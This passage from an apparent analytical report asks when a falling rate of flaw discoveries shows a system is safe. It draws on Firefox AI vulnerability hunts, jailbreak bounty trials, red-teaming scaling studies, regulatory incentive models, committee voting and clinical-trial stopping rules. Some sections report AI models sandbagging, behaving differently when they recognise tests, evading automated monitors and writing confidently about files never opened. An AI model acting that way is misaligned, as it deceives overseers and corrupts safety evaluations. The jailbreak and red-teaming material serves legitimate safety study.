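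The rise in these figures reflects more than the new model's ability. The figures count fixes, which come later than discoveries and depend on how many engineers are available. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, and some of April's fixes may be for flaws found earlier. Mozilla was also searching harder, with better tools around the model. Fuzzing and other older techniques alone accounted for about 37 fixes in April, more than the usual total for a month in 2025.

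Davi Ottenheimer, who runs a security consultancy, criticized Mozilla for not comparing Mythos Preview with cheaper models. Security Boulevard reports that he ran two of them in his own system and found eight vulnerabilities in two minutes for 75 cents. Two of the eight matched Mythos Preview's findings. If cheap models can find many of these flaws, the low numbers of 2025 are even weaker evidence that few were left.

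In April, Mozilla wrote that defects are finite and that "we are entering a world where we can finally find them all", though it later acknowledged that it had not yet done so. In November, OpenAI introduced *GPT-6 Cyber*, a model for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the model had helped find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox. Mozilla rated them high severity and began distributing updates, according to *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (EconoTimes, 2026). Some of the flaws may be in code written since April, or in files that Mozilla had not yet asked a model to examine. Even so, the first model's success did not mean that the search was nearly over.

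Changes in counting can also create or hide a trend. In Firefox 150, Mozilla grouped 316 internally found bugs under three CVEs, which are entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, explain that Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each such bug, and warn that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) lists 167 CVEs for the release of 27 October, 108 of them high severity. The apparent jump from three CVEs to 167 does not show that more bugs were found, because the earlier three covered 316 bugs.

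### A limit that clean rounds cannot lower

A blind spot puts a limit on what clean rounds can show. In the earlier four-round example, the system had a 20 per cent chance of a serious flaw, and each round had an even chance of finding it. Suppose that a tenth of that 20 per cent is a blind spot. There is then an 18 per cent chance of a flaw that the method can find, a 2 per cent chance of one that it cannot, and an 80 per cent chance of no flaw. After n clean rounds, the chance of a flaw is

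(2 + 18 × ½ⁿ) ÷ (82 + 18 × ½ⁿ).

| Clean rounds | Chance of a flaw, no blind spot | Chance of a flaw, with the blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 7.5% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 3.8% |
| 8 | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 11 | 0.01% | 2.4% |

The chance never falls below 2 ÷ 82, or 2.4 per cent, however many clean rounds follow. An organisation that requires a chance below 2 per cent therefore cannot meet its limit with this method. If it overlooks the blind spot, it will believe after four rounds that it has met the limit, when the true chance is almost twice the limit.

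Switching to a different method can solve the problem quickly. If a method with an even chance of finding the hidden flaw has one clean round after the first eleven, the probability that the flaw remains falls to 1.2 per cent. Even a method with a one in five chance of finding it would just meet the limit.

How much a new method is worth depends on the stakes. If finding the flaw saves 10,000 units, a twelfth round with the old method saves about half a unit on average, which is less than its cost of 1 unit, so the old stopping rule would end the review. A round with the new method saves about 122 units, so the organisation should be willing to pay over 100 times as much for it as for an ordinary round.

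This calculation depends heavily on the assumed size of the blind spot, which the method's own results cannot establish. The limit is 0.25 per cent if the blind spot accounts for a hundredth of the original 20 per cent, and 11 per cent if it accounts for half. An organisation can estimate the size by checking what share of serious flaws in similar systems came to light only when someone tried another method. The Firefox evidence suggests that a tenth may be far too low for software that reviewers have mostly tested by fuzzing.

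### When thousands of hours find nothing

AI developers face the same question when attackers fail to get past a model's safeguards. A jailbreak is a way to get a model to answer requests it should refuse. A universal jailbreak works on nearly all requests in a domain, so someone could use it to get help with every step of a long and dangerous project.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes an Anthropic trial of classifiers, which are models that screen another model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by these classifiers, and about 183 actively took part. The company offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would obtain answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The attackers knew how the system was built, and most could revise a report after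 learning which answers had counted.

They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90 per cent interval from 3,242 to 7,417. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. Nine answered more than six questions at that level. Nobody answered more than six questions in the full detail of an unrestricted model, even with all of one person's reports combined.

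This is good evidence that the safeguards were hard to break, but weaker evidence about a usable product. The system refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, which Sharma and colleagues call impractically high. They then built a version that refused far fewer harmless requests, but they tested it mainly with automated attacks, and the people in the trial never targeted it.

The trial's design also shaped what the attackers looked for. They were paid once an answer reached half the full detail, so they had little reason to seek more. The best reports mostly exploited the scoring, for example with very long answers that matched many items on the marking scheme without being especially useful. Results also varied by question. Four reports succeeded on the hardest question, compared with more than 30 on the easiest. If Anthropic had asked only the hardest question, the search would have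 looked close to exhausted.

One report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but the flaw was in the software around the classifier, which kept sending text briefly after the classifier had flagged it. A review of the classifier alone would have missed this.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a later version to the public as a challenge with eight levels. Within about a week, four participants had passed all eight, and Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak. The thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak in the first trial were therefore a poor guide to how well different attackers would do against a later version. Both the attackers and the system had changed since that trial, so the challenge doesn't show which change mattered more.

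The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems, released six months apart, that the experts attacked with requests about biological misuse. The first took 10 minutes to break and the second more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies explains that the first attack was already public, while the experts had to invent the second.

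The safeguards had clearly improved, but AISI had still found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. A rule to stop after five hours without a jailbreak would have passed the second system, which the same experts broke a few hours later. At the five-hour mark, a reviewer would have seen no sign that a successful attack was close. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer, so the safeguards may still stop many people.

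The time needed to break a model also depends on what the attacker asks for. Davies gives an example of a model that withstood attacks on biological misuse for about five hours but broke in around 10 minutes on other harmful requests. Developers had concentrated on biology. A team that tests only the best-defended category will therefore see a low discovery rate and may wrongly assume it applies to the rest of the model.

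### When the system outgrows its attackers

If the same red team breaks each new model less often than the last, the models may be getting safer, or the team may no longer be capable enough to break them. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the second effect by having language models attack one another. They tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs on 50 harmful requests, using four kinds of attack that imitate human methods. They first removed the attackers' safety training, because many models refuse to take part in red teaming. They measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning.

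More capable models were better attackers, and their average success rate rose almost linearly with their scores. Success against a given target depended on the gap in capability between the two models. Attacks worked well while the attacker was at least as capable as the target, but success fell quickly once the target was ahead. This curve is S-shaped, so a red team may see little change over several generations of models and then a sudden drop. On a graph of discoveries, that drop would look much like saturation.

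Panfilov and colleagues extend the curve to human red teams, which they treat as an attacker with a fixed score of 0.898, and predict that people will succeed less often as models improve. The forecast is rough because an academic test measures only part of what makes someone good at deceiving a model. People also learn and can use AI tools. Davies says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders have made progress.

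AISI's results seem to point the other way. In data from a public competition with human attackers, it found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, so capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation). AISI attributes resistance mainly to the effort developers put into defences. Both findings can be true if skilled people were still ahead of all the models in the competition, so that the steep part of the curve had not yet begun. Panfilov and colleagues also found four early Llama models that were much harder to break than their capability would predict, which they attribute to heavy safety training. Capability is therefore a poor substitute for testing a model's defences, but if the attackers in a test are weak, a low success rate is not good evidence that the defences work.

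A falling discovery rate is most misleading when a developer publishes a model's weights, because the safeguards in those copies stay the same while attackers gain access to more capable models. A rate that has fallen to zero against today's attackers may rise again without any change to the released model.

### When the search itself weakens

The discovery rate also falls when reviewers do less. In the earlier example, a red team found 40 flaws in its first ten days and 24 in the next ten, which suggested that 36 remained. If managers had moved two-fifths of the team to another project after day ten, the remaining members would have found flaws at the same rate per person as before. The data would then give no sign that flaws were running out and no basis for the estimate of 36. Reviewers also find fewer flaws when they are tired or spend more of their time writing up earlier findings, which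 is harder to notice because the recorded hours stay the same.

Scoring errors can make attacks look less successful than they were. Drawing on their experience of building an automated security tester, Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Agentic Security* against recording an attack as failed when the scoring program could not judge the result. Answers that are cut off, or that hedge while partly complying, are especially hard to score, and they often come from attacks that were working. Suppose 50 of 1,000 attacks succeed, but the program cannot score 100 of the results, including 30 successes. If the team counts those 100 as failures, it reports a success rate of 2 per cent when the true rate is 5. An honest report would give a range of 2 to 12 per cent.

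A better scoring program can also cause a misleading fall in the discovery rate. In an illustrative calculation by Noumi and colleagues, a first program marks 330 of 1,000 attacks as successful, but only 45 of those are. A second program then removes 256 false alarms, leaving 74 attacks marked as successful. If a team added the second program halfway through its review, its apparent successes would fall by more than three-quarters, even if the model and the attacks stayed the same.

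Severity ratings can be wrong too. InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber showed 30 known Firefox problems to be more serious than people had thought. If a stopping rule counts only severe flaws, underrating them lowers the count without reducing the danger.

AI reviewers can fail in less familiar ways. In one of Noumi and colleagues' projects, a provider's change to a safety filter caused the model that wrote the attack prompts to refuse work it had done the week before. If nobody had noticed, the target would have appeared more secure. In another case, an AI agent ran for so long that its earliest evidence no longer fitted in its working memory, and it wrote confidently about files it had never opened. Results also vary when nothing is wrong. Two customers who repeated a scan of unchanged code got different numbers of findings, so a small fall between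 two rounds may be due to chance.

A falling discovery rate can mislead if the AI system under review behaves well only when it recognises a test, because more tests of the same kind will keep giving clean results. The system can also underperform deliberately, which is usually called sandbagging. AISI, which looked at models released up to October 2025, found that they can sandbag when instructed to, sometimes subtly enough to escape automated monitors. It also searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests for models that reasoned about sandbagging and found none, though its monitor could detect only what the models wrote down. In a few cases, however, models noticed the evaluation and acted differently.

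An AI reviewer might also accept a red-teaming task and put in less effort without saying so, instead of refusing openly as many models do. Suppose this lowered its chance of finding the flaw in each round of the four-round example from 50 per cent to 30 per cent. Four clean rounds would then leave a 5.7 per cent chance of a flaw instead of 1.5 per cent. An open refusal would cause much less trouble because the team would know that the round had not taken place.

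### How to check whether a lull is real

An organisation can check how well its reviewers are searching by planting known flaws without telling them and counting how many they find. If a team finds nine of ten planted flaws in its first month and four of ten in its third, its search has probably become weaker, and the organisation should not take a fall in real discoveries as a sign that few are left to find. Planted flaws are less dependable for estimating how many real flaws remain.

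A team that finds all ten planted flaws could still be missing about a quarter of flaws like them, because a team with a 74 per cent chance of finding each one would find all ten about 5 per cent of the time. Planted flaws also can't include kinds that the people planting them haven't thought of. Real flaws that another method found later are a better test. Mozilla could, for example, run a new testing tool on a version of Firefox from before April 2026 and count how many of the 271 flaws it finds.

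Noumi and colleagues recommend giving AI reviewers a set of routine trial tasks at the start of every campaign, so that a change in the reviewer is not mistaken for a more secure target. The tasks should look like the real work, since a model might recognise a test and try harder. To detect silent underperformance, an organisation can also give a model the same planted flaw twice, once in a safety review and once in an ordinary debugging task. If the model finds the flaw only when debugging, it was probably able but unwilling to find it in the safety review.

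A fresh team is the natural remedy when reviewers are tired or managers have moved them elsewhere. It helps much less with blind spots if the newcomers have the same training and tools. Before hiring a new team, managers can check whether discoveries have fallen per hour or only per week. If only the weekly figure has fallen, restoring the original team may be enough.

The strongest evidence is for changing the method, and it comes from Firefox. Noumi and colleagues explain why the method matters in security testing. They divide flaws by the method that can find them, such as reading the code, running the program or combining several minor weaknesses into one attack. If a review uses only methods that can find 70 per cent of the flaws, it will miss the other 30 per cent however good its tools are, apart from lucky accidents. Panfilov and colleagues note a similar division in attacks on language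 models. Automated attacks with access to a model's inner workings find strange inputs that people miss, while people have invented strategies that automated systems do not devise on their own.

Changing the review method can help show whether a lull in discoveries is real. If the new method immediately finds serious flaws, the lull reflected the old method's limits. If it finds nothing, and it has recently found serious flaws in comparable systems, the lull is much more likely to be real. Without that record, the new method may have found nothing because it doesn't work.

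It also helps to find out why attacks failed. Outside researchers had several times broken out of Firefox's sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, by using one particular weakness. Mozilla changed the design to close off the whole route instead of repairing each case. When it later examined the AI system's logs, it saw many attempts to escape this way that the new design had stopped. Those failures are better evidence than a count of clean tests, though only about this route, because the attacker tried a method that had worked before and Mozilla could explain why it no longer did.

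A stronger attacker is the best answer to a capability gap, but also the hardest to obtain. The most capable models may be available only to selected partners, as GPT-6 Cyber was at its launch, or may refuse the work. Before publishing weights, a developer also has to consider attackers that do not exist yet. The developer can partly compensate by giving current attackers advantages that real ones would lack, such as a description of the defences and feedback on each attempt, as Anthropic did in its first trial. It can also run the same attacks with several models of different strengths. If the success rate rises steadily with attacker strength, a low rate for the strongest model available today is likely to be temporary.

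## Who gains from stopping early, and who should decide?

In the calculations so far, all the consequences of a decision fell on the organisation that made it. In practice, a developer usually profits from a release whether or not the system has a hidden flaw, and much of the harm from a flaw falls on other people. The developer therefore gains from ending the review as soon as the evidence is good enough to win approval. An evaluator who bears the harm but doesn't pay for the review gains from asking for more evidence.

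### When one side pays and the other approves

Henry and Ottaviani model this conflict by splitting Wald's single decision-maker into a developer and an evaluator. The developer pays for research and gains the same amount from approval whether the product is good or bad. The evaluator gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. Both see every result and lose from delay, and neither can reverse an approval. The developer can abandon the research at any time, so its interests always determine how much bad news it takes to end the project.

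The model compares three ways of dividing the remaining power. Under developer authority, the developer may ask for approval only once, and the evaluator must answer yes or no. The developer asks as soon as the evaluator is willing to approve. At that point the evaluator is indifferent between approving and rejecting, so it gains nothing from the research.

If the evaluator can instead keep asking for more evidence, approval requires a stronger case. But the developer then has more to prove and gives up sooner after bad results, so good products with poor early results are more likely to be abandoned.

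An evaluator that can commit to a standard in advance does better by setting it somewhat lower than the one it would otherwise insist on. The lower standard encourages the developer to keep testing, and both sides are better off than when the evaluator can keep asking for more evidence.

The benchmark is again Wald's single decision-maker, who here counts both sides' gains and costs. If research is free and delay does no harm, commitment matches this benchmark, while developer authority lets through too many bad products. If research is costly, all three arrangements abandon too many good products, because the developer ignores what the evaluator would gain from continuing. Developer authority abandons the fewest good products and is the best of the three once research is expensive enough.

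A simplified example shows why. Suppose a system has a 50 per cent chance of a serious flaw. If it is released, the developer gains 50 units either way, while the public gains 50 if the system is sound and loses 100 if it is flawed. If there is a flaw, each round of review has a 50 per cent chance of finding it, and finding it ends the project. The public also loses 1 unit to delay with each round. The evaluator represents the public, so it will approve release once the chance of a flaw is no more than a third, which takes one round that finds no flaw.

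| Clean rounds required | Chance of releasing a flawed system | Public's average gain | Developer's average gain if a round costs it 1 | Developer's average gain if a round costs it 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | −1.0 | 36.5 | 22.5 |
| 2 | 12.5% | 10.8 | 29.5 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 6.3% | 16.4 | 25.8 | −7.5 |
| 6 | 0.8% | 20.2 | 21.4 | −34.4 |

When the developer decides, the review ends after one clean round. If rounds are cheap, an evaluator who can commit to a stopping rule will require six, which is best for the public and raises the combined gain from 35.5 units to 41.6. If rounds are expensive, the evaluator requires only two, because the developer would refuse to start a review of three or more. The combined gain then falls from 21.5 units to 15.8, because the second round costs the developer more than it saves the public.

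### Harm that neither side counts

The case for developer authority already accounts for irreversibility, since nobody in Henry and Ottaviani's model can withdraw an approval. But their measure of welfare includes only the developer and the evaluator. If a flawed release also harms bystanders by 100 units, then with expensive rounds developer authority produces an average loss of 3.5 units, while the two-round rule still produces a gain of about 3. Developer authority loses its advantage once the harm to bystanders exceeds 46 units, less than half the harm the evaluator already counts.

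The remedy is to make the evaluator count this harm too. The evaluator would then treat a flawed release as a loss of 200 units and approve only when the chance of a flaw is 20 per cent or less. Even a developer with authority would need two clean rounds to meet that threshold. If the full loss were 1,000 units, approval would require five clean rounds. The developer would not pay for that many, and in this example not releasing would be the best outcome for everyone together.

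Developer authority is therefore defensible only if the person who decides on the release represents everyone it could harm, which a director whose bonus depends on the launch does not. In the model, the developer's profit also has the same weight as the public's safety. Giving that profit less weight further weakens the case for developer authority.

### What withdrawal adds

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) adds a second phase, in which people continue to learn after release and can withdraw the product. Without regulation, the firm in the model would release the product at once and never withdraw it. The paper compares liability, forced withdrawal, and a system in which a regulator controls both approval and withdrawal.

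Liability charges the firm for the time a bad product spends on the market. Charging for the full harm works perfectly if the firm also receives the full benefit of a good product. But Henry and colleagues show that when a product also benefits people who never bought it, as a vaccine does, full liability makes firms abandon testing too early, so the best charge is below the full harm. Forced withdrawal lets the firm keep what it earned before the order, so the firm is willing to test for longer than under a liability charge that would lead it to withdraw at the same point.

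When a regulator can use all these tools, the best combination depends on how much a good product benefits people other than the firm. If this benefit is small, the regulator should set the ideal standards for approval and withdrawal and use liability to discourage firms from persisting with poor products. If it is large, the regulator should drop liability and relax both standards. Henry and colleagues apply this to COVID-19 vaccines, where governments sped up approval and protected manufacturers from lawsuits.

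This argument for leniency is much weaker when withdrawal is impossible. Suppose a system will run for ten months unless it is withdrawn. A sound system brings society 10 units of benefit a month, while a flawed one does 20 units of harm a month, and the flaw becomes obvious after one month. If the developer can withdraw the system then, releasing it untested is better than never releasing it as long as the chance of a flaw is below 83 per cent. If the developer has published the weights and cannot withdraw them, the limit falls to 33 per cent.

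Liability is also less effective when weights are published, because it can make a developer more careful beforehand but can't induce the developer to take them back. Henry and colleagues note a similar problem when harm comes in a single accident, since the firm then has no reason to withdraw after paying. Nor can a firm pay for damage greater than its assets. The decision before release therefore has to prevent harm that withdrawal and liability would otherwise help prevent.

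### How committees stop

Both models treat the evaluator as one person, but a committee often makes the final decision. *Deliberating Collective Decisions* (Chan, Suen and colleagues, 2018) extends Wald's theory to committees whose members see the same evidence but differ in patience and in how much they fear each error. It finds that committees deliberate longer and decide more accurately when members are more patient or have more diverse preferences, or when the voting rule is closer to unanimity. It also finds that majority rule gives impatient members too much influence.

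*Does Majority Rule Produce Hasty Decisions?* (Chan and Suen, 2012), an earlier paper that became part of this work, explains how one impatient person can end a discussion. Imagine a panel of three that decides by majority. The first member leans towards release, the second leans towards rejection, and the third is impatient and will vote for whichever option looks slightly better. The second member would like more evidence, but if the next result is good, the third will side with the first and the panel will choose release. The second member therefore votes to reject now, while the third might still agree. The first member has the same reason to hurry, so the panel decides almost at once.

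Requiring more than a simple majority prevents this, because one impatient member can no longer give a side the votes it needs to win. One very patient member also can't prolong the review forever unless the rule is unanimity. But such a committee tends to deliberate for too long. Chan and Suen find that when members differ only in patience or only in preferences, most prefer simple majority rule. Chan and colleagues find that members of a balanced committee would all rather let a moderate chair decide when to stop than require unanimity.

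*Individual and Collective Information Acquisition* (Reshidi, Lizzeri and colleagues, 2022) tested such rules in a laboratory with 254 people. Participants had to guess which of two states was true. The states started out equally likely, and a display showed the current probability of each. A correct guess earned $2, and waiting cost 40 cents a minute. The best strategy was to stop when the probability of one state reached 81 per cent, whether people decided alone or in groups of three.

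| Who decided | Average certainty at the decision | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Best strategy | 81% | 39 seconds |
| Individuals | 77% | 34 seconds |
| Groups, majority rule | 73% | 23 seconds |
| Groups, unanimity | 82% | 47 seconds |

Unanimous groups waited longer simply because they had to wait for their most demanding member. Majority groups decided sooner than expected from the mix of individuals in them. Reshidi and colleagues suggest that people wanted to vote before the other two members decided the outcome. All participants had the same interests, so this haste arose without the conflicts in Chan and Suen's model.

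Real committees also talk before voting, which may reduce the effect of the voting rule. *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (Goeree and Yariv, 2011) found that discussion made the outcomes under majority, two-thirds and unanimity rules much more alike, and improved them all. Committees can also gather too much information. *The Role of Information in Collective Decisions* (Figueroa, Guerra and Silva, 2026) shows that members sometimes vote for information that they would not pay for on their own.

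Irreversible decisions may call for more than a bare majority for a further reason, which is that setting the required majority too low can do much more damage than setting it too high. Moldovanu and Rosar (2021) find this in *Brexit*, which studies an electorate that votes repeatedly on whether to take an irreversible step. Their working paper, *Brexit Dynamic Voting with an Irreversible Option*, finds that requiring a majority in two consecutive periods avoids hasty exits, even if the threshold isn't exactly right. A developer could similarly require two votes, some weeks apart, before publishing a model's weights.

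### What critics gain

A critic rewarded for each flaw will stop when the expected reward from another round is less than its cost, which may be well before the organisation should stop. In the earlier four-round example, finding the flaw saved the organisation 100 units and each round cost 1. If an outside critic bears that cost and receives 20 units for finding the flaw, the critic will stop after two clean rounds, when the chance of a flaw is still 5.9 per cent, although the organisation would want four.

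A larger reward would keep the critic working longer, but it would also increase the temptation to report one flaw as several, or to look only for the kinds of flaw that are easiest to prove. Paying by the hour avoids both problems but gives critics no financial reason to find anything. An organisation can pay by the hour for agreed work and add a bonus that depends on how severe the flaws are.

Employees may have more to lose from a false alarm than to gain from a correct warning. Suppose an engineer who delays a launch over a flaw that isn't real loses four times as much standing as one who prevents a disaster gains. An engineer who cares only about standing will keep quiet until at least 80 per cent sure that the flaw is real. If releasing a flawed system does 100 units of harm and releasing a sound one brings 50 units of benefit, the organisation should refuse release once the probability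 of a flaw exceeds about 33 per cent. Engineers who are between 33 and 80 per cent sure would therefore stay silent about concerns that should stop the launch. The organisation can reduce the risk of speaking up by letting engineers report a concern and a rough probability without having to recommend a delay.

Some critics have the opposite incentive, because they have built their reputation on objecting. Suppose one of them objects to 90 per cent of flawed systems and 80 per cent of sound ones. If a system has a 20 per cent chance of a flaw, this critic's objection raises that chance only to 22 per cent. An objection from someone who objects to 60 per cent of flawed systems and 10 per cent of sound ones raises it to 60 per cent. The organisation should still examine the habitual objector's reasons, since a reproducible flaw is real whoever reports it. But a rule that lets any unresolved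 objection block a release gives the habitual objector a veto.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

If everyone agrees that a system is ready, managers can ask someone to argue the opposite. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment on whether such a devil's advocate is as useful as a person who really disagrees. Participants considered how much compensation someone should receive, and saw arguments that seemed to come from other people. Most of these people favoured a low amount, but one dissenter favoured a high one. The dissenter's arguments were the same for all participants, but some believed they were sincere, while others knew the experimenter had assigned the role. Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case.

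The assigned role mainly led people to think of more support for their original view. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, followed this up by measuring the number and quality of the solutions people proposed, and varied whether participants knew the devil's advocate's real opinion. Sincere dissent worked better than every version of the assigned role. In the interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says it is impossible to argue properly with someone who is only pretending.

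In another experiment, with 201 employees and managers, real disagreement was better than an assigned devil's advocate at preventing groups from seeking mainly information that supported the option they already favoured. A review panel faces a similar choice when it decides which tests to request.

Disagreement can help even when the dissenter is wrong. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked 135 groups of three to choose the best of four job candidates. They divided the information so that no member could identify the best candidate alone. Groups that began by agreeing on a wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups that began with different preferences succeeded significantly more often, even when no member initially favoured the right candidate, mainly because they discussed the case more intensively.

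Earlier results were less clear. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues report that in a 1985 experiment by Stasser and Titus, 12 per cent of divided groups found the best option, compared with 24 per cent of groups that agreed. In a 2002 study, the rates were 0 per cent for groups that agreed, 5 per cent for groups with one dissenter and 50 per cent for groups in which all three members disagreed. But that study offered only three options, so one member of every fully divided group had favoured the right answer from the start. The 2006 experiment added a fourth option to separate the effect of disagreement from that of having a member who was right.

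Assigned dissent is still better than none. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite reviews that found it improves group decisions, though they note that the improvement may come from the more structured discussion. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, compared two forms of assigned dissent in 25 groups. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer than groups that debated two opposing plans.

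None of these experiments involved searching a technical system for flaws, and a red team's working attack is persuasive even if its author thinks the system is safe. Sincere doubt probably matters more when a panel has to judge how serious a finding is or whether to look further. For that work, managers should find people who already doubt the system before they assign anyone to argue against it.

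### A fixed rule or room for surprises

Committing to a stopping rule in advance assures the developer that the evaluator won't demand a seventh round after six clean ones, and the evaluator that the developer can't stop at the first good result. A regulator makes a similar commitment when it sets a deadline for its own decision.

A fixed rule also guards against impatience. Participants in Reshidi and colleagues' experiment accepted less and less certainty the longer they had waited, although the best threshold never changed. Individuals who had to choose their waiting time in advance chose 42 seconds on average, when 30 would have been best, and earned less than those who could stop at any time. But under majority rule, decisions were slightly more accurate with a fixed time, at 74 per cent certainty instead of 73. Reshidi and colleagues suggest that fixing the time may be better when a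 committee's decision affects so many people that the delay matters little by comparison.

In a 2014 draft of their model, Henry and Ottaviani consider an evaluator who commits to doing its own research after the developer hands over its results, much as outside assessors at AI companies may do. Because the developer expects the extra scrutiny, it abandons its own research sooner. Henry and Ottaviani conclude that drug regulators should commit to standards of evidence rather than to a procedure like this.

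But such a promise is hard to keep, because once the developer has paid for the agreed tests, the evaluator would like to ask for one more. Henry and Ottaviani describe a proof by McClellan that an evaluator should promise to lower the standard after enough bad results, though never so far that approval would do the evaluator more harm than good. This keeps a discouraged developer testing, but it would be reckless for a system that could harm bystanders, because the standard would fall just when the evidence looked worst.

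These models also assume that the evaluator knows in advance what kinds of result might appear and what each would mean. But a red team may discover a class of flaw that nobody had considered, or learn that the AI model recognised the tests. A stopping rule written before the discovery may then count rounds whose results no longer mean anything.

A promise can be credible even if it leaves some discretion. In the example with expensive rounds, the developer expects to gain 5 units from a two-round review and lose 7.5 from a three-round one, so it will take part if it thinks the chance of a third round is below 40 per cent. The evaluator can keep that chance low by listing in advance the events that would reopen the review, such as a new class of serious flaw, a repair that retrains the model or proof that a test did not work. Someone who does not gain from the launch should decide whether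 any of these events has happened.

The same freedom should not extend to ending the review early because the results look good. A lull in discoveries doesn't necessarily mean that few problems remain, but the developer benefits from treating it as good news. For a reversible release, even the right to reconsider an approval may need limits. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study cases in which the most useful evidence appears only after an activity has begun and undoing it is costly. They find conditions under which a regulator should promise not to reconsider. If the developer is going to publish a model's weights, which can't be recalled, the evaluator has to use any freedom to respond to surprises before then.

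## How does drug approval decide that the evidence is enough?

Drug regulators have put much of this theory into practice. A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and both sides know most of the rules before the decisive trial begins. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, describe the usual route. A firm tests thousands of compounds to find one worth trying in people. Human trials then take five to ten years and involve thousands of patients, and about 90 per cent of the drugs that enter them never reach the market. The firm submits its results in an application that can run to 100,000 pages. The FDA receives 100 to 150 applications a year and approves about 60 per cent.

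Researchers have to decide when a trial has run long enough, and the FDA has to decide when it has seen enough evidence to approve the drug.

### Looking at a trial before it ends

Large trials often include interim analyses, which compare the groups while the trial is running. If a drug clearly works, continuing the trial withholds it from patients in the control group. But each additional look at the data raises the chance of a false positive. With five evenly spaced looks, each at the usual 5 per cent level, a useless drug has about a 14 per cent chance of appearing to make a difference at least once.

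Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, simulated a trial of a treatment that does nothing. About two-fifths of the way through, 45 of 143 patients in one group had a good outcome, compared with 29 of 143 in the other. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the treatment has no effect, was 0.042. Researchers usually call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05, so a careless team would have stopped the trial. At the end of the trial, the difference in good outcomes was still 16 patients, but each group was much larger, so the p-value was 0.212.

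Group sequential methods solve this by fixing the number of looks in advance and setting a stricter threshold for each. The thresholds apply to z, the observed difference divided by its standard error. Pocock's boundary requires a z of at least 2.41 at every one of five looks. O'Brien and Fleming's requires 2.04 × √(5/k) at look k, which falls from 4.56 at the first look to 2.04 at the fifth. Peto's requires overwhelming evidence at every look except the last. The table gives these thresholds as p-values.

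| Share of data collected | Pocock | Peto | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.000005 |
| 40% | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.0013 |
| 60% | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| 80% | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.023 |
| 100% | 0.016 | 0.05 | 0.041 |

Pocock's boundary makes early stopping easiest, but a trial that runs to the end with a p-value of 0.03 fails under it and passes under the other two. O'Brien and Fleming's boundary makes it nearly impossible to stop at the first look, and its threshold at the last look is only slightly stricter than it would be without the earlier looks. Ciolino and colleagues consider it perhaps the most intuitive of the three, because early results are the least stable.

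Trials seldom reach exactly 20 or 40 per cent of their data on the day of a planned meeting. An error-spending function handles this by setting how much of the permitted 5 per cent error the researchers may have used by any stage. *An automated platform trial framework for A/B testing* gives functions that approximate the older boundaries. If t is the share of the data collected and α is the total error allowed, the Pocock type spends α × ln[1 + (e − 1)t]. Halfway through, it has used 3.1 of the 5 percentage points, while the O'Brien–Fleming type has used 0.6. The researchers can then move an interim analysis by a few weeks, as long as they don't use the results to choose the date.

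The choice of boundary can determine whether a trial continues. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* reanalysed a trial in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, as if it had used different stopping rules. Two-thirds of the way through, patients on the new treatment were getting worse or dying at 87 or 88 per cent of the rate in the other group, depending on the design. The trial would have continued under an O'Brien–Fleming rule but ended for futility under a Pocock rule, which required that figure to be below 85 per cent by then.

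Stopping for futility means ending a trial that is unlikely to succeed if it continues. Researchers often calculate the chance of a significant final result given the data so far, and consider stopping when it is below 10 or 20 per cent. Ciolino and colleagues describe a trial of intensive glucose control after a stroke, planned for 1,400 patients. It stopped after 1,151, with good outcomes in 20.5 per cent of the intensive group and 21.6 per cent of the standard group. A futility rule cannot increase the number of useless drugs that pass, but it does lead researchers to abandon some effective ones.

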